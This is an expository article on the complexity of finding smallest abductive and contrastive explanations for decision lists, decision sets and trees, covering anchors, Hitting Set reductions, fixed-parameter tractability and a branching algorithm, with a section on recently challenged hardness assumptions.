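# The parameterised complexity of finding small explanations for decision lists and other interpretable classifiers

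## Rule lists, decision trees and the explanations of their decisions

A classifier is a procedure that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications to grant and loan applications to refuse. Some classifiers consist entirely of if-then rules. A decision list checks its rules in order, and the first rule that applies determines the class. A decision set has unordered rules, and a decision tree arranges its conditions as a branching series of questions. Machine-learning researchers usually call these models interpretable because a person can read every rule, and contrast them with neural networks, which use long chains of arithmetic on learned numbers.

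A separate explanation of each decision may seem unnecessary when the rules are visible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) takes roughly this position, saying that inherently interpretable models "provide their own explanations". *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) cites an earlier, opposing warning from Zachary Lipton that neither rule-based systems nor decision trees are "intrinsically interpretable".

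An applicant rejected by a decision list may want to know which facts in the application determined the decision, or what would have had to be different to change it. Both questions have exact answers, and the applicant will want a short one. Finding the shortest answer can be computationally hard, even when the whole model is visible. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows when the search is feasible for decision trees, decision sets and decision lists.

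### Models built from rules

A binary feature is a property that an input either has (value 1) or lacks (value 0). Conditions such as "income above 30,000" turn numerical facts into binary features. An example assigns 0 or 1 to every feature, so n features allow 2^n examples. A model puts each example into class 0 or class 1. Having only two classes loses little, because for a single model with more classes, one can rename the class of interest 1 and all the others 0.

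A term is a conjunction of conditions of the form "feature f has value b". It applies to an example that meets all its conditions, so the empty term applies to every example. A rule is a term together with a class. A decision list is a sequence of rules whose last rule has the empty term, so every example gets a class.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, in the conference version of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, illustrate the definitions with a list L over three features x, y and z:

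- r1: if x = 1 and y = 1, then class 0
- r2: else if x = 0 and z = 0, then class 1
- r3: else if y = 0 and z = 1, then class 0
- r4: else class 1

Three features allow eight examples, few enough to write out.

| x | y | z | Deciding rule | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | r2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | r3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | r2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | r4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | r4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | r3 | 0 |
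| 1 | 1 | 0 | r1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | r1 | 0 |

The example e has x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1. Rule r1 requires x = 1 and rule r2 requires z = 0, so neither applies. Both conditions of r3 hold, so the class of e is 0.

A decision set consists of a collection of terms and a default class b. An example to which no term applies gets class b, and every other example gets the opposite class. We can turn a decision set into a decision list by writing its terms as rules for the opposite class, then adding the empty rule for class b. The order of the terms doesn't matter because their rules all assign the same class. The conversion adds one rule and lengthens no term, so an algorithm that explains decision lists also explains decision sets.

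L comes from a decision set in this way, apart from one redundant rule, r2. Without r2, the two examples it classified reach r4, which also gives them class 1. The remaining rules form the decision set with the terms "x = 1 and y = 1" and "y = 0 and z = 1" and the default class 1.

Some authors use "decision set" more loosely and allow terms for several classes. Two rules with different classes may then apply to the same example, a defect that *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) calls negative overlap. The model then needs some way to break the tie. Negative overlap cannot occur when all terms are for the same class.

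A decision tree tests one feature at each inner node and follows the branch for its value until it reaches a leaf, which is labelled with a class. One tree that agrees with L on all eight examples first tests y, then tests z if y = 0 or x if y = 1. In both cases, the value 1 in the second test leads to class 0 and the value 0 leads to class 1. Every path from the root to a leaf amounts to a rule. Since each example follows exactly one path, these rules need no order and no default.

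### Four kinds of explanation

An applicant who asks why they were refused wants facts that were enough for the refusal. A local abductive explanation formalises this. A model M gives each example e a class M(e). A set A of features is a local abductive explanation for e if every example with the same values as e on A also gets the class M(e), whatever the values of its other features.

For L and the example e = (0, 0, 1), the set {y, z} has this property. Only two examples have y = 0 and z = 1, namely (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and L puts both into class 0. Nothing else of that size or smaller will do:

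- {x}, {y} and {x, y} all fail because of (0, 0, 0), which agrees with e on x and y but has class 1.
- {z} and {x, z} fail because of (0, 1, 1), which agrees with e on x and z and also has class 1.

So {y, z} is the smallest abductive explanation, and the value of x was irrelevant to the decision.

A local contrastive explanation tells an applicant what would have changed the outcome. It is a set A of features such that some example e' differs from e only on features in A and has M(e') ≠ M(e). In L, changing y alone turns e into (0, 1, 1), which has class 1, so {y} is a contrastive explanation. So is {z}, because (0, 0, 0) also has class 1. Changing x alone gives (1, 0, 1), which still has class 0, so {x} is not one.

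A set A of features is a contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside A are not an abductive explanation, since some change to A flips the class exactly when the other features do not guarantee it. Guaranteeing a decision is computationally harder than flipping it because the guarantee must hold for every example that agrees with the fixed features, whereas a flip requires only one example with a different class.

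Both notions also have a global version, which concerns the model's behaviour in general rather than its decision on a particular example. A global explanation is a partial assignment, that is, a choice of values for some of the features. It is a global abductive explanation for class c if every example that agrees with it gets class c, and a global contrastive explanation for c if no such example does. In L, the assignment x = 1, y = 1 forces class 0, so it is a global abductive explanation for class 0. The assignment x = 0, z = 0 excludes class 0, so it is a global contrastive explanation for class 0. Because there are only two classes, the second assignment is also a global abductive explanation for class 1.

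### Minimal is not the same as smallest

An explanation stays valid when features are added to it. Fixing more values still guarantees the decision, and if changing some features can alter the decision, the same change is still possible when more features are allowed to change. The set of all features is therefore always a valid but useless abductive explanation.

Shorter explanations are more useful. With n binary features, an abductive explanation of size k fixes the class of 2^(n−k) examples, so each feature dropped doubles the number of examples it covers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) argue in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that a sufficient set gives more information about the decision when it contains fewer features. Shorter contrastive explanations have a more practical benefit, since they leave fewer features to change.

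A "short" explanation can be either minimal, meaning that it stops being an explanation if any feature is removed, or smallest, meaning that no explanation has fewer features. Every smallest explanation is minimal, but many minimal ones are not smallest. In L, for example, rule r1 gives (1, 1, 1) class 0. Changing x alone produces (0, 1, 1), which has class 1, so {x} is a contrastive explanation. Changing y alone or z alone leaves the class at 0, but changing both produces (1, 0, 0), which has class 1. So {y, z} is also minimal, but someone who followed it as advice would change two features when changing one was enough.

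The same gap exists for abductive explanations. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give a list that, with binary features, reads:

- if f1 = 1 and f2 = 1, then class 0
- else if f3 = 0, then class 1
- else class 0

The example with all three features at 1 gets class 0 from the first rule. The set {f1, f2} guarantees this class, and removing either feature loses the guarantee. The set {f3} also guarantees it, because the middle rule cannot apply when f3 = 1 and the other two rules both assign class 0.

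A simple way to look for a minimal explanation is to start with all the features and drop them one at a time, keeping a feature only when the rest would not suffice without it. The result depends on the order in which features are dropped. In the list above, dropping f3 first leads to {f1, f2}, whereas dropping f1 and then f2 leads to {f3}. The procedure does not show whether a smaller explanation exists, so finding a smallest one is a separate problem.

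### Why the rule that applied is not an explanation

The rule that decided the case does not always explain the decision to the applicant. It does for e in the list L, because the conditions of r3 are exactly y = 0 and z = 1.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, show how it goes wrong with a list over six features, f1 to f6:

- if f1 = 1 and f3 = 1, then class 1
- else if f2 = 1, f4 = 1 and f6 = 1, then class 0
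- else if f1 = 0 and f3 = 1, then class 1
- else if f4 = 1 and f6 = 1, then class 0
- else if f1 = 0 and f3 = 0, then class 1
- else if f6 = 1, then class 0
- else class 1

Consider the example in which f2, f4 and f6 are 1 and the rest are 0. The rule on f2, f4 and f6 decides it, and the class is 0. Those three conditions do not guarantee class 0, though. If f1 and f3 both switch to 1, the rule at the top of the list takes over and the class becomes 1. A correct explanation has to block that rule, and f3 = 0 does so. Once f3 is fixed at 0, the condition on f2 turns out to be superfluous, because without it the rule on f4 and f6 gives class 0 all the same. The smallest explanation is {f3, f4, f6}. It contains a feature that the deciding rule never mentions and omits one that it does. (Blocking the top rule with f1 = 0 instead gives {f1, f2, f4, f6}, which is minimal but has four features.)

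The problem is clearest with default rules. In L, the example (0, 1, 1) reaches r4, whose term is empty. If this empty term were an explanation, every example would get class 1, which is false. The real explanation is {x, y}, because x = 0 rules out r1, y = 1 rules out r3, and all the remaining rules give class 1. The example (1, 0, 0) also reaches r4, but its smallest explanation is {y, z}.

Trees and decision sets avoid part of this problem. In a tree, the path an example follows always guarantees the class. A term that applies in a decision set does too, since no term there leads to the other class. Both the path and the term can still contain redundant conditions. Suppose a tree computes the same function as L but tests x first, then y, then z where necessary. The path for e then has three conditions, x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1, although x is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a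 proof that, for any number m of features, there are trees with a path that tests all m features when one is enough. They also found a path with 19 conditions, at least 10 of them redundant, in a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe how to extend the deciding rule of a list by hand into a sufficient explanation. Their method takes all the features of that rule and, for every earlier rule with a different class, adds the feature of the first condition that the example violates. The result is always sufficient, because the deciding rule still applies and no earlier rule for another class can, but it is often longer than necessary. When they applied the method to lists trained with CN2, a standard rule-learning algorithm, the average share of superfluous features reached about 50% on the worst datasets. For one family of decision trees,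 with the path as the explanation, the corresponding figure was about 60%. These shares were measured against minimal explanations and would be at least as high against smallest ones.

For decision sets in the looser sense, with terms for several classes, Siala and colleagues give conditions under which a rule can safely be read off as an explanation. If a rule applies and overlaps with no rule for another class, its features guarantee the class. If in addition the set has no negative overlap anywhere and the rule has no redundant conditions, its features form a minimal explanation, though not necessarily a smallest one. They tested common software and found that it mostly does not produce such models. In decision sets from the Orange toolkit, on average about half of the pairs of rules with different classes overlapped. In those from Boomer the figure was 99%, though Boomer combines overlapping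 rules on purpose to gain accuracy.

Decision trees can contain redundant conditions even though their paths do not overlap. All 175 scikit-learn classification trees that Siala and colleagues could analyse within an hour contained at least one condition that other paths to the same class made unnecessary, and on average a third of the conditions were unnecessary in this way. Of 177 trees produced by software that searches for optimal trees, 135 had such conditions, which made up about 10% of the conditions in those 135 trees. Better learning software therefore reduces redundancy, but it does not remove the need to compute explanations.

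### From prime implicants to a measure of interpretability

The idea of an abductive explanation predates the name and appears in Boolean logic as the prime implicant. A term is an implicant of a function if the function has value 1 on every input that satisfies the term. It is a prime implicant if removing any condition would stop it from being an implicant. A minimal abductive explanation for an example in class 1, written as a term with the example's feature values, is a prime implicant of the classifier that the example satisfies. For class 0, it is a prime implicant of the classifier's negation.

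Ordyniak and colleagues trace how the notion entered research on explanation under several names. Shih, Choi and Darwiche wrote of prime-implicant explanations in 2018. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva reached the notion in 2019 through abduction, reasoning that looks for hypotheses from which an observation would follow. Darwiche and co-authors prefer the term "sufficient reason". Contrastive explanations go back to the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 work on questions of the form "why this rather than that?".

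Barceló and colleagues used these notions to compare how interpretable different classes of models are. In their example, a journal lets a machine reject papers. The journal might tell an author that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas, which is a smallest contrastive explanation. Or it might say that any paper of more than 10 pages in a font below 11 points is rejected whatever else it contains, which is an abductive explanation. Each type of request for an explanation defines a computational problem, which may be easier for one class of models than for another. Barceló and colleagues call a class C1 strictly more interpretable than C2 with respect to a request if the problem for C1 is in a complexity class K1, the problem for C2 is hard for a class K2, and K1 is strictly contained in K2.

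By this standard, decision trees and linear models are both more interpretable than neural networks, as most people would expect, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Which of the two is more interpretable depends on the query. Finding the smallest change that flips a decision takes polynomial time for both. Finding a smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time for linear models but is NP-complete for decision trees. Counting the completions of a partly specified input that get class 1 is easy for trees but hard for linear models. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) later extended the approach from single decisions to a model's overall behaviour for the same three types of model.

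Barceló and colleagues did not claim that their ranking rests on the right definition of interpretability, which most authors tie to human judgement, and they pointed out that the ranking changes with the choice of request. They also criticised their own reliance on worst cases, since a problem can be NP-complete because of inputs that nobody meets in practice. They suggested looking for parameters that describe more precisely when a given kind of model is hard to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues carry out this type of analysis for decision trees, decision sets and decision lists, with the size of the explanation as one of the main parameters.

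## Measuring difficulty by the size of the answer

Barceló and colleagues showed that finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is NP-complete, but we can infer little from this about how long it takes to find one with three features. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning at most n^c steps, where n is the input size and c is a constant. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. All known algorithms for NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time on some inputs.

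This classification depends only on the size of the whole input, so it doesn't distinguish a running time that grows very rapidly with the number of features from one that does so only with the length of the explanation. The difference matters greatly to someone who wants a short explanation of a large model.

Suppose a model has 100 features and we want an explanation with at most five. The obvious method tests every set of five features. Smaller sets need no separate test, because an explanation stays valid when features are added. There are 75,287,520 sets of five, and with 1,000 features there are about 8.25 trillion. Suppose instead that a search can always find three features of which at least one must belong to the explanation. It tries adding each of the three, and repeats this until it has chosen five features. That makes 3^5 = 243 branches whether the model has 100 features or 1,000,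 although each branch takes longer in a larger model.

### The parameterised classes

Parameterised complexity is the branch of computer science that studies this difference. A parameterised problem attaches a number k, the parameter, to every input. When the parameter is explanation size, the problem is to decide whether the example has an explanation with at most k features. Solving it for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer is yes gives the smallest size. Other quantities, such as the term size a, can also be parameters, and "parameterised by k + a" means that both numbers are treated as small.

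A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where f is any computable function and c does not depend on k. The usual example is Vertex Cover, which asks for at most k vertices of a graph that together touch every edge. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recalls the standard algorithm, which repeatedly picks an edge that no chosen vertex touches and tries both of its endpoints, since one of them has to be in the solution. This takes 2^k times a polynomial in n.

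A problem is in XP if some algorithm solves it in time n^f(k). Every FPT problem is also in XP. Clique, which asks for k vertices with an edge between every two of them, is in XP because one can try every set of k vertices. The running time is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, an FPT running time of 2^k · n is about a million, whereas n^k is 10^30.

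An FPT algorithm can still be slow, because f can be any computable function, even a tower of exponentials. Rod Downey and Michael Fellows, who founded the field, proposed comparing algorithms by the largest k for which f(k) stays within about 10^20, a generous limit on the steps of any real computation. The function 3^k stays within this limit up to k = 41, and 10^k up to k = 20. Both values are large enough for explanations meant for people to read.

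To show that a problem is probably not FPT, researchers take a problem they already believe is hard and translate it into the new one. The translation must be a parameter-preserving reduction, or FPT reduction, which means that it preserves the answer, runs in FPT time and produces an instance whose parameter is at most some computable function of the original parameter. For example, swapping edges and non-edges is a parameter-preserving reduction from Clique to Independent Set, the problem of finding k vertices with no edges between them, because k stays the same.

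Many ordinary reductions fail the condition on the parameter. In a graph with n vertices, the vertices outside a vertex cover of size k form an independent set of size n − k. This gives a reduction from Vertex Cover to Independent Set that is good enough to prove NP-hardness, but it changes the parameter from k to n − k, which no function of k alone can bound. This is why Vertex Cover can be FPT even though Independent Set probably isn't.

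W[1] can be defined as the class of parameterised problems with an FPT reduction to Clique. A problem, such as Independent Set, is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] has an FPT reduction to it. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for Clique, which researchers have looked for without success for decades.

The class W[2] contains W[1], so W[2]-hardness is at least as strong a sign of difficulty. The textbook W[2]-hard problem is Dominating Set, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. The difference between the two levels is roughly that checking a dominating set involves every vertex of the graph, while checking a clique involves only the pairs among the k chosen vertices.

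A problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard for some constant value of the parameter. Graph colouring, with the number of colours as the parameter, is para-NP-hard because it is NP-hard with three colours. Unless P = NP, a para-NP-hard problem is not even in XP, since an n^f(k) algorithm would run in polynomial time when k is fixed at that constant. Para-coNP-hardness is the counterpart for coNP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Deciding whether every possible example satisfies at least one term in a collection is coNP-hard even if no term has more than three conditions, so the problem is para-coNP-hard with term size as the parameter.

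### Hitting Set and its branching algorithm

Many results on explanations start from a problem called Hitting Set. Given a family of sets and a number k, the task is to choose at most k elements so that every set contains at least one of them. If every set has two elements, the sets are the edges of a graph and the problem is Vertex Cover.

The algorithm for Vertex Cover extends to sets with at most d elements. It starts with nothing chosen and proceeds as follows:

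1. If the chosen elements hit every set, report them and stop.
2. If some set is still unhit but k elements are already in use, abandon this branch.
3. Otherwise, take any unhit set. For each of its elements in turn, add that element to the choice and go back to step 1.

For the sets {p, q, r}, {p, s}, {q, s} and {r, s} with k = 2, the search starts with {p, q, r} and tries p, which leaves {q, s} and {r, s} unhit. It then takes {q, s}. Adding q fails because {r, s} is still unhit and two elements have already been chosen, but adding s succeeds, so {p, s} is a solution. With k = 1, the search tries p, q and r, and each leaves some set unhit. The smallest hitting set therefore has two elements.

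The search never misses a solution. Suppose that H is a hitting set with at most k elements. The choice starts empty, so it lies inside H. Whenever the current choice lies inside H but leaves some set unhit, H contains an element of that set that is not yet in the choice. One of the branches adds this element, so the choice on that branch still lies inside H. Since H has at most k elements, this can happen at most k times before the choice hits every set.

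Each step of the search splits into at most d branches, and each branch makes at most k choices, so the search tree has at most d^k leaves. Level i of the tree has at most d^i nodes, which gives fewer than 2d^k nodes in total for d ≥ 2. The algorithm makes one pass over the sets at each node, so Hitting Set is FPT when parameterised by k + d.

If the search continues after its first success, it finds every minimal hitting set with at most k elements. The same proof applies. When H is minimal, no proper subset of H hits every set, so a branch that picks only elements of H must end with H. This is useful when solutions other than the smallest are also of interest.

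Without a bound on d, a set may contain almost all the elements. The tree can then have about n^k leaves, which is no better than trying every subset of size k. A fixed-parameter algorithm is unlikely to exist, because Hitting Set parameterised by k alone is W[2]-hard. This follows from the W[2]-hardness of Dominating Set, which is the special case of Hitting Set with one set for each vertex, containing that vertex and its neighbours. A choice of k vertices hits all these sets exactly when it is a dominating set.

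Bounding d alone doesn't help either. Vertex Cover is Hitting Set with d = 2 and is NP-hard, so Hitting Set is para-NP-hard when d is the only parameter.

### Anchors, an explanation problem that is Hitting Set

Sometimes nobody can inspect a model's rules, and the only evidence is a sample of inputs and the classes the model gave them. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced the anchor in 2018 as a kind of explanation for this situation. An anchor for an example x is a set A of features such that no example in the sample with a different class from x matches x on every feature in A. If income and age form an anchor for an applicant who was refused a loan, then no one in the sample with the same income and age got a loan.

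An anchor is a weaker form of abductive explanation because its guarantee covers only the examples in a sample. The two would be the same if the sample contained all 2^n possible examples, but real samples are far smaller. For the decision list L over x, y and z from the previous section, the smallest abductive explanation for the example (0, 0, 1) is {y, z}. In a sample that omits only (0, 1, 1), the smaller set {z} is an anchor, because all the remaining examples of class 1 have z = 0.

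*The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) gave the first complexity analysis of finding small anchors. Each example in the sample whose class differs from that of x (an "opposing" example) defines a set of features, namely those on which it differs from x. A set of features is an anchor exactly when it hits all of these sets, which links the problem directly to Hitting Set.

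In the paper's illustration, a sample over six features contains three opposing examples, which differ from x on {f1, f4, f5, f6}, {f3, f5, f6} and {f1, f3, f4, f6}. Since f6 is in all three sets, {f6} is the smallest anchor. The set {f1, f3} also hits all three and is minimal, because f1 is not in {f3, f5, f6} and f3 is not in {f1, f4, f5, f6}.

The smallest anchor, f6, isn't obviously better here than f1 and f3 together. All four of the other examples in the sample with the class of x agree with x on f1 and f3, but only one agrees with x on f6. Ordyniak and colleagues call the number of agreeing examples the coverage of an anchor. Over all possible inputs, fewer features always mean more coverage, but in a sample, a small anchor can rest on a feature value that few other examples share. They therefore ask for an anchor with at most k features and coverage at least c.

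The translation also works in the other direction, which is how Ordyniak and colleagues prove hardness. Given any instance of Hitting Set, they create one binary feature for each element and give x class 1 and the value 0 on every feature. For each set, they add an example of class 0 that has the value 1 on exactly the features in that set. The four sets in the earlier illustration become the examples 1110, 1001, 0101 and 0011 over the features p, q, r and s. The anchors for x are then the hitting sets of the original family, with the same k. Since Hitting Set is W[2]-hard in k, so is finding small anchors, even with no coverage required (c = 0).

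Trying all sets of at most k features takes time proportional to |F|^k · |E| · k, where |F| is the number of features and |E| is the number of examples in the sample, so the problem is in XP.

The branching algorithm is faster when the sets are small. The size of the largest set is the largest number of features on which any opposing example differs from x, which Ordyniak and colleagues write as δmax. Their algorithm lists all minimal anchors with at most k features, using at most δmax^k branches, and counts the coverage of each. It can ignore anchors that aren't minimal, because dropping a superfluous feature never reduces coverage. The total time is at most proportional to δmax^k · |I| · |E| · k, where |I| is the size of the input, so the problem is FPT when parameterised by k + δmax. With δmax = 10 and k = 5, there are at most 100,000 branches, however many features the model has.

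Whether δmax is small depends on the data. Ordyniak and Szeider observed in 2021 that, in real datasets, the largest difference between any two examples tends to be surprisingly small. The number needed for an anchor cannot be larger, since it involves only differences between x and opposing examples. But an example that disagrees with x on 60 features makes the bound useless, because with k = 5 it allows about 778 million branches, more than the number of five-feature subsets of 100 features.

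The problem remains NP-hard even when δmax = 2 and c = 0, as one would expect from Vertex Cover, so a small δmax alone does not make it tractable.

Ordyniak and colleagues also tried two parameters that describe the structure of the sample. They draw a graph with a vertex for each example and each feature, and an edge wherever an example differs from x on a feature. Rank-width is low when one can repeatedly split this graph into parts with simple connections between them. Twin-width is a more permissive measure: bounded rank-width implies bounded twin-width, but not the reverse. If the rank-width is small, an algorithm that works its way up from small parts of the graph finds the smallest anchor with the required coverage, however large that anchor is. If only the twin-width is small, the problem stays NP-hard, though it becomes FPT once k is small too. (That last algorithm needs a decomposition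 of the graph that proves the twin-width is small.)

Ordyniak and colleagues settled all 2^5 = 32 combinations of the parameters k, c, δmax, rank-width and twin-width, including the empty one.

| Parameters in the combination | Combinations | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-width, with or without any others | 16 | FPT |
| k with δmax, twin-width or both, but no rank-width | 6 | FPT |
| k alone, or k and c | 2 | W[2]-hard, in XP |
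| Neither k nor rank-width | 8 | Para-NP-hard |

Of the parameter combinations, 22 are FPT, 2 are W[2]-hard but in XP, and 8 are para-NP-hard. Adding the required coverage c to a combination never changes its class. Bounding explanation size alone only brings the problem down from para-NP-hard to XP. For the problem to be FPT, something else must also be small, and bounding δmax limits the number of choices at each step of the search.

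Anchors have an unusually direct connection to Hitting Set, because the sets to hit come from the sample itself. For a decision list, an algorithm searching for the smallest change that flips a decision has to get its choices from the rules, and a hardness proof has to build a model that encodes a Hitting Set instance.

### What the hardness results assume

The reduction from Hitting Set to anchors is proven, but going from "W[2]-hard" to "not FPT" requires the unproven assumption that FPT and W[2] are different classes. Likewise, a para-NP-hard problem lies outside XP only if P ≠ NP. Mathematicians have proved that FPT is strictly smaller than XP, but not which of the inclusions between them are strict.

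Molter describes FPT ≠ W[1] as the standard intractability assumption of parameterised complexity, analogous in role to P ≠ NP. It is the stronger assumption because it implies P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then Clique has a polynomial-time algorithm, so FPT = W[1]. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies FPT ≠ W[1].

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reported that most researchers believe the classes differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gave P ≠ NP a probability of 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% the month before.

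The drop came after a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was refuted. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a collection of clauses with three literals each. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that beat this bound. OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) times a polynomial, and its exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A simpler refutation followed within a month, reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

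This matters here because ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1], so refuting ETH removes one reason to believe that the two classes differ. They could still differ, and Fortnow stressed that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. But the refutation came fairly close to showing that they are equal. Molter recalls that a version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class inside W[1]. The new algorithms refute that version too, so M[1] equals FPT, but they do not give an FPT algorithm for Clique.

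More precise lower bounds based on ETH did lose their justification. Under ETH, no algorithm could find a clique of size k in time f(k) · n^o(k), which made trying all subsets essentially optimal. Molter notes that this bound now follows from Szeider's new hypothesis about cliques in graphs whose vertices form a k × k grid. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) suggests returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker assumption from 1990 that preserves many other ETH-based bounds with a slightly smaller exponent.

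The refutation of two other popular hardness assumptions in the same period, both by tiny margins, raises the question of how much confidence FPT ≠ W[1] still deserves. Anthropic found an algorithm that decides in time O(n^1.9992) whether three of n integers add up to zero, where most experts thought n^2 was essentially the limit. It also found a similar improvement for shortest paths. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed such assumptions. For P ≠ NP, the argument that convinced him most was that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. He knew no comparable argument for the three refuted assumptions, only that many people had tried and failed to beat them.

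Downey and Fellows argue that FPT ≠ W[1] is about as compelling an assumption as P ≠ NP, because deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine can accept its input within k steps is complete for W[1]. An FPT algorithm for Clique could therefore be used to determine, in time f(k) · n^c, what an arbitrary program can do in k steps with many possible moves at each. That seems a good reason to keep using the assumption, though with less confidence than before October 2026.

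None of the anchor results depends on ETH. The new algorithms also make no practical difference yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

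## A branching search for the smallest change that flips a decision list

A smallest contrastive explanation is easy to find in a decision tree. To reach a leaf, an example only has to meet the conditions on the path from the root. So for each leaf of the other class, we count the conditions on its path that the example violates. For the leaf with the lowest count, the features in the violated conditions form a smallest explanation.

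The tree for L in the first section tests y, then z if y = 0 or x if y = 1. Its two leaves of class 1 are at the ends of the paths "y = 0, z = 0" and "y = 1, x = 0". The example e = (0, 0, 1), which gets class 0, violates one condition on each path. Changing z leads to the first leaf and changing y leads to the second, so {z} and {y} are both smallest contrastive explanations.

The count can't be too low, because changing exactly the violated features takes the example to the leaf. It can't be too high either, because every example that reaches the leaf differs from e on at least those features. (This assumes that no path demands both values of the same feature. No example can follow such a path, and it is easy to remove beforehand.)

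Barceló and colleagues compute the same minimum in a single pass through the tree, working upwards from the leaves. Each node gets a cost, which is the smallest number of changes that lead from there to a leaf of the other class. A leaf costs 0 if it has the other class and ∞ if it has the class of e. For a node that tests a feature f,

cost(node) = min(cost(s), 1 + cost(d)),

where s is the child for the value that e has on f, and d is the child for the different value. In the tree for L, the node that tests z costs 1 and the node that tests x costs 0. The root tests y and e has y = 0, so the root costs min(1, 1 + 0) = 1.

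The pass takes linear time. It also works for free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge, as long as no path tests a feature twice. Such a diagram can have exponentially more paths than nodes, so checking the paths one by one would be slow, but the pass computes only one number per node. Barceló and colleagues took the method from Shih, Choi and Darwiche, who had used it for diagrams that test the features in a fixed order.

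### Rules that block other rules

In a decision list, a rule decides an example only if every earlier rule fails, so counting the conditions that the example violates in a rule gives wrong answers. In L, r3 gives e class 0, so e never reaches the default rule r4, which has class 1 and no conditions. The count for r4 is zero, but we have to change e to make r3 fail before r4 can decide it, and that change may make another rule apply. For instance, r1 puts the example (1, 1, 1) into class 0. Changing y makes r1 fail but makes r3 apply, so the class is still 0.

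Translating the list into a tree would avoid the problem, but the tree can be exponentially larger. Take a decision set with default class 0 and m terms, from "x1 = 1 and y1 = 1" to "xm = 1 and ym = 1". There are 2^m examples in which exactly one feature of each pair is 0, and they all get class 0. No two of them can share a leaf in a tree for this set. Any two disagree on both features of some pair, so a path to a shared leaf could not test either feature. We could then set both to 1 and stay at the same leaf, although the class should now be 1. With 30 such terms, the tree therefore needs more than a billion leaves.

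The obvious alternative is to try every set of at most k features. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that this takes about n^k classifications for any model, because each set needs only one test. If A is a smallest contrastive explanation, then any example of the other class that differs from e only on A must differ on all of A, since otherwise a smaller set would do. So it is enough to flip every feature in A and check whether the resulting example, e_A, has the other class. We want to find a smallest A for which it does, but without trying n^k sets.

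### The algorithm

Ordyniak and colleagues use the fact that e_A has the other class exactly when some rule of that class decides it. Their algorithm takes each rule of that class in turn as the target and computes the smallest set A of at most k features such that the target decides e_A. The smallest of these sets is the answer.

The search for one target works as follows:

1. Put into A every feature on which e violates a condition of the target. If A has more than k features, give up on this target.
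2. If no rule before the target applies to e_A, report A.
3. Otherwise, take any earlier rule that applies to e_A. List the features in its term that are not in A and do not occur in the target. If there are none, or if A already has k features, abandon this branch.
4. For each listed feature in turn, add it to A and go back to step 2.

The flips in step 1 are unavoidable, because the target has to apply. Steps 3 and 4 make an obstructing rule fail by breaking one of its conditions. The list of features to flip leaves out those in A, because flipping one back would undo an earlier choice, and the target's features, because the example must continue to meet the target's conditions.

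In the list L of Ordyniak and colleagues, the rules of class 1 are r2, which requires x = 0 and z = 0, and r4, which has no conditions. These two rules are the targets for e = (0, 0, 1). With k = 2, the search proceeds as follows.

| Target | A | e_A | Earlier rule that applies | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r2 | {z} | (0, 0, 0) | none | report {z} |
| r4 | { } | (0, 0, 1) | r3 | try y and z |
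| r4 | {y} | (0, 1, 1) | none | report {y} |
| r4 | {z} | (0, 0, 0) | r2 | try x |
| r4 | {x, z} | (1, 0, 0) | none | report {x, z} |

For the target r2, the example violates only z = 0. Flipping z doesn't make r1 apply, because x = 0. For the target r4, the search has to make r3 fail by changing y or z. Changing y is enough, but changing z makes r2 apply, and then the only way to stop r2 is to change x. The smallest sets are {z} and {y}, as in the tree.

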